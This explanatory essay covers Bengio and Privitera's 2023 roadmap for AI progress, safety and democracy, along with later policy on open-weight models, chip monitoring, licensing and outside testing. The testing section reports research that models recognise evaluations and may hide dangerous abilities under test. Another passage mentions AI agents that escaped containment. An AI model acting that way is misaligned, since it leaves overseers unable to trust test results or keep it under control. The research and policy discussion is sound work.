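# Bengio and Privitera's 2023 roadmap for AI progress with safety and democracy

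## The op-ed, its authors and its occasion

"How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy" is an opinion article that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Daniel Privitera, the head of a think tank on AI risk, wrote for TIME magazine in the autumn of 2023. Governments were then preparing for the first global summit on AI, at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio and Privitera propose four policies, which they call a "Beneficial AI Roadmap", to serve progress, safety and democratic participation together. They reject an assumption common in the public debate at the time, that a country had to choose between fast progress and caution, and that caution might mean leaving the decisions to a few officials and companies.

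TIME has run the op-ed under two headlines. It links to an essay that Bengio published in September 2023, so it came out after that essay. It was out by the week of the summit, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, recommended it in its newsletter, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*.

### The authors in 2023

Bengio was the more famous of the two. He was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, according to the Journal of Democracy's author page, *Yoshua Bengio*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simulated neurons on large amounts of data. Nearly all of today's AI is based on this method. TIME's September 2023 profile,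 *Yoshua Bengio*, credited him with showing in 2003 that such a network could learn the patterns of human language by predicting the next word, as ChatGPT does. His later warnings about where language models were heading therefore concerned a technology he had helped to start, and he told TIME how hard he found it to think that his life's work might turn out to be catastrophic.

In November 2023, the news service Table.Media introduced Privitera as the founder and executive director of KIRA, the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, and a doctoral candidate at Oxford. The interview, *AI Act* (2023), was about the European Union's AI law, and Privitera wanted strict rules for the strongest models only. KIRA is an independent think tank in Berlin, according to Tech Policy Press's page on *Philip Fox*, who works there. Bengio thanked Privitera for feedback on the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua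 Bengio* (2023), which Bengio presented to a US Senate forum on 6 December. Privitera also became a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, according to AIDAQ's speaker profile *Daniel Privitera*.

### Bengio's turn to AI risk

Bengio had worried about the social effects of AI for years. In 2017 he helped draw up the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI and the Asilomar AI Principles, two early codes of conduct for the field. In 2023 he changed his mind about how much time was left. He later wrote in TIME that his perspective "completely changed" that January, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was less worried by the chatbot's abilities than by the evidence of how far private companies had already come towards human-level AI and beyond.

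Bengio went public in March, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Fortune (2023) dated to 29 March. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. On 30 May, Bengio and Hinton joined the heads of several AI companies in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who worked for Meta, publicly disagreed with both documents.

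The press tended to portray Bengio as an inventor who regretted his invention. The day after the extinction statement, the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a remark he denied making. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a post on his website, he asked why researchers who are generally rational and share humanist values disagree so strongly about the largest risks, a question more relevant to the op-ed. Part of his answer was that everyone involved, himself included, needed more humility.

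In the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to the US Senate and dated 25 July, Bengio reported that many leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence, which they had once thought was decades or even centuries away. They included all three Turing laureates, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, the three agreed more about how fast AI was advancing than about how dangerous it was. According to TIME, Bengio estimated that AI would outperform people at every task in 5 to 20 years. Hinton had separately reached the same estimate.

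Bengio still did not oppose the technology. In his *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a working group of the US government's AI advisory committee that met on 3 August, he found it plausible that human-level AI could be worth quadrillions of dollars. But he wrote that the world would get these benefits only if it also dealt with the risks. These ranged from bias and discrimination, which researchers already understood fairly well, to misuse within one to three years. The op-ed made much of the same argument two or three months later.

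Bengio made democracy a central concern in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), a September essay in the *Journal of Democracy* to which the op-ed links. He feared that without regulation AI would concentrate wealth and power in a few people, companies and countries. At the extreme, a handful of individuals in control of superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history. He also thought that democracies would handle the technology more safely than dictatorships. He compared a dictator to a machine-learning system that settles on the interpretation that best fits the data and acts on it with unwarranted confidence, and a democracy to a Bayesian system, which weighs all the plausible interpretations by their probability and combines them before it decides. The analogy does not prove much, because voters and parliaments do not reliably weigh opinions by the evidence for them, and it fits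 an ideal democracy better than most real ones. Bengio's other reason, which is simpler and perhaps stronger, is that a regime whose main concern is to stay in power will give less attention to dangers that fall on everyone else.

Bengio also saw a problem for his own side. If governments license AI developers and restrict the open distribution of very powerful models, the few laboratories still allowed to work on them gain the kind of power he feared. He had published this concern that safety measures can weaken democracy before he and Privitera argued that safety and democracy need not conflict.

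In October he and Hinton led a group of 24 authors who published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short consensus paper. The group included academics from China and the West, and nobody from industry. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to gain much more insight into AI development, to hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and to be ready to license or even pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. One co-author described the paper online as the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do "aside from pausing AI". *Science* published a revised version on 20 May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

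Between March and October, Bengio moved from asking companies to stop towards saying what they and governments should do. The op-ed comes from this later phase and is the most conciliatory thing he put his name to that year.

### The quarrels before Bletchley Park

The British government had announced in June that it would host an AI summit. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and dealt mainly with "frontier AI", meaning the newest and most powerful systems. Other governments hurried to announce measures of their own before it began. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the G7 released a code of conduct for developers the same day. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on working together to identify AI risks. The summit also led to the International AI Safety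 Report.

In the months before the op-ed, there were two disputes about AI, one of them over progress and safety. Enthusiasts for rapid development, some of whom called themselves accelerationists, thought regulation would delay cures and economic growth to guard against speculative dangers. They called their opponents doomers. Their opponents answered that companies were racing to build systems nobody knew how to control. Some people took a position in between. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told a US Senate forum on 24 October that innovation and safety could coexist, but only with government oversight.

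The other quarrel divided people who all wanted AI regulated. Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and misinformation had documented harm to people, and many of them resented the attention given to hypothetical human extinction. Some critics also suspected that the company executives who signed the May statement wanted good publicity, or rules that would suit their own firms. Those who feared future systems replied that it would be too late to prepare once the danger had arrived. Researchers concerned with existing harms were bound to see the summit's interest in frontier AI as siding with those who feared future systems.

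Bengio and colleagues wrote that the choice between ongoing harms and emerging risks was "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and remedies. The notes to his interview on the podcast Obsolete likewise list his view that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is false. Around the time of the summit, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, also published a joint letter asking American lawmakers to address both kinds of harm. Bengio and Privitera went further than most by treating democracy as a separate value alongside progress and safety.

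### Some technical terms

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many kinds of task, and other people build products on it. Older AI systems mostly did one job, such as filtering spam or playing chess. GPT-4 could write software, translate and summarise a contract, and Bengio and colleagues cite work in which outside researchers soon adapted it to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. This versatility is awkward for lawmakers because a law that sorts AI by purpose, such as medical device or hiring tool, has no obvious place for a model with no particular purpose. In November 2023, negotiations on the EU's AI Act broke off over a dispute about such models, Table.Media reported.

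Developers train a model by having computers process an enormous body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or *weights*, until the model predicts that text well. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion operations, or about 8 followed by 23 zeros, which keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and in 2023 Bengio and colleagues expected that the richest companies would soon be able to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. Chips are also physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power, so a government can hope to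 track them.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta's Llama models were the best-known examples in 2023. People often call such models open source, although the developer may keep the training data private. Publishing the weights lets universities and small companies work with a strong model without asking permission. But the developer cannot recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous flaw, and users can remove the safeguards with a little further training.

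*Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to see how badly it can behave. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Testers of a language model might try to get instructions for making a weapon, or working code for a cyberattack, and then report the results so the developer can fix the problem. A company can red-team its own product, but it has an interest in the result, which is why many proposals from 2023 call for outside testers.

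### Three values and four goals

Bengio and Privitera use *progress* to mean both advances in AI and the benefits people expect from them, such as cures, higher productivity and help with climate change. They use *safety* more narrowly than people usually do, to mean protection against the misuse of AI and against AI that escapes human control. A hiring program that discriminates against women is harmful, but it is not a safety problem in this sense. Bengio had made the same distinction in his September essay, where he separated deliberate misuse, unintended harm such as discrimination, and loss of control, and then wrote mainly about misuse and loss of control.

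*Democratic participation* is the public's continued share in deciding how AI is built and used and who benefits from it. A country where everyone had a free chatbot would still have little democratic participation if three companies decided what the chatbot could do and who earned money from it.

The assumption that these values must be traded against one another has a name, the "transformative technology trilemma", which comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Some of the hostility between the camps may also have been false polarization, people's tendency to think they disagree more than they do. Against the trilemma Bengio and Privitera set the four goals of their roadmap:

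1. Invest in beneficial uses of the AI that already exists, so that people gain from it without waiting for more powerful systems.
2. Boost research on trustworthy AI, including safe systems that could defend people against misused or uncontrolled ones.
3. Democratize the oversight of AI, so that the public has a say in where the technology goes.
4. Monitor and evaluate AI progress, so that governments know who is able to build powerful models and what those models can do.

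## Whether progress, safety and participation can be had together

### The trilemma

Bengio and Privitera reject a trilemma from the whitepaper with which Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that designs and tests new ways for groups to make decisions. The whitepaper defines progress as advancing technological capabilities, participation as public input and self-determination, and safety as avoiding disproportionate risks. It describes three ways that assuming a trade-off between them goes wrong.

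*Capitalist acceleration* gives up safety for progress. Markets steer the technology, and the public takes part mainly by buying and investing. This spreads decisions over many people and pays for advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but it leaves a start-up free to use CRISPR on a pathogen. AI adds a further worry, because a market that reduces many values to profit would be directing a machine that reduces them to a reward signal.

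*Authoritarian technocracy* gives up participation for safety by trusting only a few companies or states with dangerous technology. The whitepaper's example is China's response to Covid. Central control may make it easier to coordinate against a pandemic, but planners lack information scattered among millions of people. China's zero-Covid policy ended in protests and an abrupt reversal.

*Shared stagnation* gives up progress for participation. Its supporters distrust new technology and prefer local production and direct democracy. They pursue these aims through regulation, antitrust law or outright halts. Their approach protects privacy and spreads wealth, but it leads to too little investment in things like nuclear power and new medicines.

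In all three cases, the value that isn't prioritized is still preserved at a basic level, so this trilemma is less strict than the usual "pick two". It is also a claim about what people assume. The Collective Intelligence Project wants a fourth path that serves all three values, but says that when "trade-offs must be made", people should base them on evidence about outcomes and public preferences. Its founders evidently expect some trade-offs to remain. The TIME headline, which refers to progress "without sacrificing" safety or democracy, is bolder.

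### False polarization

Bengio and Privitera suspect that the camps exaggerate their differences. As evidence, they link to *False polarization* by Fernbach and Van Boven (2021), a review of psychological research. In one study it covers, supporters and opponents of abortion rights judged a set of sympathetic and unsympathetic cases and guessed how the other side would judge them. Both sides substantially overestimated how extreme the other was. Pro-choice participants expected their opponents to treat sympathetic and unsympathetic cases almost alike, but the opponents judged them quite differently. American election surveys from 1960 to 2008 also show that the real gap between Democrats and Republicans grew, but that the gap people perceived was typically about twice as large.

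Fernbach and Van Boven suggest that people sort others into groups and then picture a typical member, who is more extreme than most actual members. People also simplify their opponents' reasons, and anger makes both habits worse. Accurate information seems to help. In one study, participants who learned what the other party really thought later rated their own positions as less extreme.

It is unclear how far this research applies to AI. It studies American voters guessing at the views of millions of strangers, whereas many of the leading figures in the AI dispute had published their opinions at length. The review also counts against anyone who cites it to deny that the trilemma involves trade-offs. Fernbach and Van Boven list arguing about right and wrong while ignoring costs and benefits among the simplifications that drive people apart, so on their account denying that trade-offs exist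 adds to the division.

### The argument in five steps

Bengio and Privitera's case can be laid out like this:

1. Most people want progress, safety and democratic participation.
2. Much of the apparent conflict comes from people misjudging one another.
3. Some policies serve one of these values without harming the others.
4. The four goals of the roadmap are such policies.
5. So a country does not have to choose between the values.

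It is easy to accept that most people want progress, safety and participation, partly because wanting them requires no sacrifice. Even people at the far ends of the debate often do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs in his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), but said he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology. There are exceptions, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, whose opponents were right to think he was hostile to their cause. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a long campaign against technology and life.

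A dispute over open-weight AI models in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much conflict disappears once people know what the other side thinks. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Thirty-two companies and industry groups responded with a joint statement defending open weights, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, had not signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

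So the two sides were closer than the accusations implied, and better information had narrowed their dispute to a real disagreement. Amodei wanted the government to require safety tests of sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick (2026), a critic writing on the technology site Techdirt, answered that Anthropic's conditions amounted to banning everything that makes open models good.

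Some policies surely advance progress, safety or participation without setting back the others. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. These changes are available only where current policy is poor. For example, a government that neglects both cheap research and public consultation can gain on all three values by doing some of each. Once it has made these gains, any further gain on one value means giving up some of another.

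| Policy | Progress | Safety | Participation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Public investment and citizen oversight | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Light duties on developers | 9 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Licences for a few developers | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |

All three reforms match or beat present policy on every value, so everybody has a reason to replace present policy. But voters who share all their values and understand each other perfectly still disagree about which reform to choose, because they weight those values differently. A voter who counts progress double will choose light duties, which gets 25 points against 21 for each of the other reforms. A voter who counts safety double will choose licences, with 24 points, and one who counts participation double will choose investment and oversight, with 22.

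Some of the roadmap's goals require more of a trade-off between progress, safety and participation than others. Research on trustworthy AI mostly costs money, but monitoring can lead to licences and pauses, which deliberately slow some developers. Bengio and Privitera have good grounds for thinking that governments could do better on all three values than they were doing in 2023, but that doesn't mean nobody has to choose between them.

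### What counts as progress

Under the roadmap's first goal, the one most directly about progress, Bengio and Privitera want public money to go to beneficial uses of existing AI that the market undervalues, such as tutoring, medicine and tools for public deliberation. Companies build what customers will pay for, and the people who would gain most from a tutor or a diagnosis often cannot pay much.

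Some of these uses already exist. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. The Collective Intelligence Project cites an example of deliberation in Taiwan, where volunteers used a program called Pol.is to find statements that people with different politics agreed on, and those statements became a basis for legislation. Spending on such uses can serve both progress and participation.

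Bengio and Privitera also want safety duties to fall on the makers of general-purpose models instead of the start-ups that build on them. This makes sense because the maker chose the training data, can examine the weights and can test the model once, whereas a thousand start-ups would have to repeat the work with less information. The EU's AI Act now divides the burden in much this way. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them and inform the companies that build on them. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A start-up remains responsible for its own product, but takes on a maker's duties only if it modifies the model substantially. The Act exempts makers of many open-weight models from part of the paperwork, but not makers of the most powerful ones.

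None of this offers much to people who want stronger models sooner. The first goal is mainly about progress in the benefits of AI, and much less about advances in AI itself. Accelerationists want those advances because only they can bring certain benefits. Andreessen argued in his manifesto that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths, because it delays the cures and inventions that would have prevented them. If only a stronger model can find a treatment, better use of today's models can't replace it, and a safety rule that delays the stronger model by six months also harms the people who need that treatment.

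The best answer available to Bengio and Privitera is that building stronger models as fast as possible may not be the quickest way to get their benefits. In the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and so hold back adoption. A large enough disaster could do far more harm than that. Governments can also choose which advances to speed up. Siddarth and colleagues call their trilemma a companion to differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government that follows this idea might push medical AI while holding back systems that can plan cyberattacks.

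This is a fair reply to someone who wants speed whatever the consequences. It is weaker against an accelerationist who thinks the risk of disaster is tiny, because delay would then bring almost no benefit. Shared values won't settle that disagreement, because it is about facts.

### Open-weight models

Bengio and Privitera concede that the values conflict over open-weight models, and Bengio and colleagues describe both sides in the Report. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most universities, small firms and poorer countries can afford. When weights are published, these groups can adapt a strong model to a minority language or to medical notes, and run it on their own machines without sending private data to a company. Outside researchers can also look for flaws, with no guarantee of finding them.

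The same freedom creates risks. A malicious user can remove an open model's safeguards, and can also study the model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Hosting sites can take a model down, which will stop many casual users but not determined ones. The maker of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while the maker of an open-weight model can only offer an update and hope that people install it.

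Technical defences help somewhat. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data prevented malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, although it may also remove useful knowledge. When OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that even deliberately corrupted versions did not reach its threshold for high risk. But nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how well such defences would withstand a real attack.

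One way to decide whether to release a model is by its *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This avoids blaming a new model for something any search engine can do. But Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions accumulate. If, hypothetically, each release raised the total risk by 5%, each would look acceptable compared with the last, but ten releases would raise the risk by 63%.

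They conclude that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. That condition brings back the problem of the invented voters. A government can use the evidence to estimate roughly what it would gain and lose, but it still has to decide how much each matters.

Open-weight models are now strong enough to make the decision urgent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best of them on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that combines several tests, while the leading closed model scored 368. The best public closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they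 kept private, so the true gap could be larger. In cybersecurity, where misuse is an obvious danger, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

These lags give defenders a short warning period. If testers find a dangerous ability in a new closed model, anyone may be able to download a similar model only three to seven months later, perhaps from a country with different rules. US policy on testing open-weight models has been unsteady. On 4 August 2026 the administration told AI companies that it would not safety-test them, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in Reuters's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Nine days later it was reportedly preparing to include them in voluntary testing, according to PYMNTS's *White House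 AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

In their July statement, 32 advocates of open weights argued that openness is itself a safety measure, which is a better reply than an appeal to freedom. They said attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to study and counter the attacks. The passages Xinhua quoted contain no exemption for the strongest models. The signatories also argued that if only a few companies hold capable systems, one failure can affect everyone who depends on them. Bengio would find this last point hard to dismiss, because he warned in September 2023 that restricting open distribution would concentrate power.

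The best answer is to restrict only models with dangerous capabilities and leave the rest unrestricted, which is close to Amodei's position. Defenders could still get supervised access to stronger models. Bengio and Privitera could add that access to a model is only part of democratic participation as they define it. The Māori broadcaster gains a real say over its own technology, but a company that publishes a dangerous model makes an irreversible decision for everyone else without a vote. This is a good argument for public control over the most dangerous releases, though some people who would have put those models to good use will have to ask permission or do without.

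### The case for a halt

Supporters of a halt object instead that the roadmap concedes far too much to progress. In his TIME essay, Yudkowsky argued that the most likely result of building superhuman AI with anything like present methods is that everyone on Earth dies. He thought that making it safe could easily take at least 30 years, half the time it had taken to reach the AI of 2023. If he is right, a government that funds safety research while companies keep training stronger models has already sacrificed safety.

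Bengio had signed the call for a six-month pause, so he did not reject stopping in principle. His and Privitera's best reply is that a worldwide halt requires rival countries to agree and to be able to check on one another, while governments can start on the roadmap before then. The first goal would also make a halt easier to bear, because people would lose less when training stopped if they could keep getting new tutors, diagnoses and translation tools from existing AI. The goal therefore suits supporters of a halt better than it suits accelerationists.

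The reply holds only if there is enough time, and Bengio has since become less sure that there is. In September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Nuclear arms control works by stopping countries from building weapons they would otherwise build, so similar guardrails on AI would mean giving up some progress for safety.

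## Democratic oversight, compute monitoring, licensing and outside testing

Bengio and Privitera use "democratizing AI" to mean oversight, giving the public the power to decide what rules AI developers must follow. Companies that publish their models tend to use the phrase to mean access, so that anyone can use a model or download and change it.

Bengio and Privitera want binding national laws built on agile principles, so that a regulator can update the technical details as AI changes. They also want a minimal set of global rules for AI research and development, and don't want governments to rely on voluntary commitments alone. Seven AI companies had made such commitments at the White House in July 2023. A company that keeps an expensive promise can lose business to one that doesn't, whereas a law imposes the same cost on both. At a later panel on AI agents that had escaped containment,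 Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting of such incidents.

Global rules are harder to get. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote and the op-ed links to, outlines an organisation that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. Its precedents include the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's civil aviation body. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that standards may not keep up with the technology, and that a country expecting to gain from fast AI development has a reason to stay out. In his statement to the US Senate forum that December, Bengio suggested that signatories might exclude other countries from the AI supply chain. Exclusion only works as a threat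 against countries that can't make their own chips.

### Tracking the chips

Rules about training are of little use if nobody can tell who is training what, so Bengio and Privitera propose monitoring compute. They link to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which describes how a government could check large training runs without seeing a company's secrets.

The scheme starts with software built into the chip, which occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory and stores a digital fingerprint of the snapshot. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it matches only that snapshot, which the owner has to keep.

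The developer also keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the code, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run and repeat them on computers they trust. If training on the recorded data turns one saved copy into the next, and the copies match the fingerprints on the chips, the transcript is probably accurate. The inspectors can then use it to check whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much compute.

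All this fails if a developer can train on chips the government doesn't know about, so the last part of the scheme is to track chip sales. Very few factories make advanced AI chips. A government could keep a directory of every chip and its owner, and send inspectors to check that the chips are where they should be. The scheme doesn't cover consumer devices.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a company owns 20,000 chips and secretly uses a tenth of them for a forbidden training run. A randomly chosen chip has a 90% chance of showing no sign of the run, so the chance that 44 such chips all show no sign of it is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%.

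Shavit presents the scheme as a set of engineering problems, some of them unsolved. One is how to stop a developer from forging a transcript that leads to the right weights. Another is how to secure the chip's software against an owner with physical access and plenty of time.

Bengio and Privitera use 20,000 chips as an example of a stock worth knowing about. A leading chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they achieve 40% of that. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

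20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These chips would pass that threshold in about two weeks. California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶ operations, which they would reach after about 145 days. The developer of the 90-day run would therefore face the heaviest European duties but none under the Californian law. President Biden's 2023 order also used 10²⁶ as a threshold for reporting, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes.

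Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. To the extent that better algorithms cause this drop, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations will later need fewer and fall below the threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, but it will then cover more and more small developers.

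The more serious objection is that developers now get many of their gains after the main training run. In the second edition of the Report, Bengio and colleagues describe the growing importance of post-training, which refines a finished model, and of letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. Lawmakers can count the compute used in post-training, as California does, but they can't do the same for compute at the time of use, because it isn't a fixed property of the model. A company can make the same weights far more capable by using more compute on each answer, or by having thousands of copies work together.

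This weakens training thresholds more than chip tracking. A company also needs chips to run thousands of copies of a model, and a register of chip owners would show who has enough of them. But Shavit designed the on-chip records to detect training, and a government that also wanted to monitor use would have to look much more closely at what customers do with AI. Many people who would accept a register of chips would object to that.

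### Licences and the few who would hold them

A register lists the developers able to train a powerful model, and a licensing regime determines which of them may do so. Under the licensing Bengio described to the Senate forum, a developer would have to show with scientific evidence that a potentially dangerous system was safe enough before fully training and deploying it, much as a drug company must with a new medicine. If the government had to find the danger itself, companies would have little reason to look for it. He also wanted the regulator to be able to stop a project and to hold a one-way off-switch for the finished system.

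The analogy with drug approval is weaker than it looks, because drug trials measure a known kind of harm in a sample of patients, and there is no agreed test for whether an AI will escape control. Regulators might therefore approve nothing if they are strict, or any system with enough paperwork if they are lenient.

Free-market critics worry more about who benefits from licensing. An article from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, warns that it can protect established companies and shut out new ones. A large company can afford lawyers and a safety team, and may even welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't meet. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, worries more that officials will abuse the power to license. Officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which may start as reasonable safety measures and end as control over what models are allowed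 to output. Licensing also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing of them to include free-speech protections.

A system that approves only a few "responsible" laboratories closely resembles authoritarian technocracy, the Collective Intelligence Project's name for giving up participation for safety. Bengio and Privitera distinguish access from oversight, and would probably answer that although only a few organisations may build the most dangerous systems, the public decides through its laws which ones may do so and what they must do. In his Senate statement Bengio went further and proposed several non-profit laboratories, funded by governments and spread across liberal democracies. Their boards would include independent academics,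 civil society and representatives of other countries. If one laboratory's AI went out of control or fell into the wrong hands, the others could help to defend against it.

This answer is good in principle, but it makes the defence of licensing depend on the quality of the oversight, which takes much longer to build than a list of approved companies. If a government starts with the list and postpones the oversight, the result is a technocracy.

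### Testing by outsiders

Bengio and Privitera also want mandatory external evaluation, in which outsiders red-team a model before its release. When the model refuses a request, good testers rephrase it, give the model tools and more time, or train it a little further, because a determined criminal would do the same. Even so, a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, since the testers may not have tried hard enough.

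Testing has since become harder because models have learned to recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The score measured how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then, and in the Report's 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected because models can recognize tests.

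If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, its results won't show how it behaves the rest of the time. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has detected the test. The second method requires deep access, which companies are unlikely to grant to every outside tester who asks. The law would therefore have to guarantee testers more than a few weeks with the public version of the product.

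### The laws that passed and the ones that didn't

The EU has come closest to what Bengio and Privitera asked for. Its AI Act is a binding law that an elected parliament debated and passed in public. Makers of models with systemic risk must red-team them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also adjust the compute threshold without a new law, which is roughly what agile principles require. The Act is weaker on outside testing. The Commission may appoint independent experts to examine a model, but companies are generally expected to bring in external evaluators only under a voluntary code of practice, which allows exceptions.

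Canada, where Bengio lives, has no such law. The government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament suspended.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans, a way to shut their models down and yearly independent audits. Bengio supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, but they must disclose how much they used them.

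California kept the transparency requirements but dropped the compulsory audits. The federal government objected even to these lighter requirements. In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to preempt or penalise burdensome state AI laws, according to the law firm DWT (2025), which expected the states to challenge any concrete steps.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The federal government then began to control AI releases itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, in which the National Security Agency runs classified tests (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The order explicitly states that it does not create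 a licence requirement. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, it could hardly have created one, because mandatory licensing needs a basis in statute and the order names none.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different method, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Xinhua reported. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation.

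On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to launch it widely. In July officials also began to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the process "opaque, almost vibes-based".

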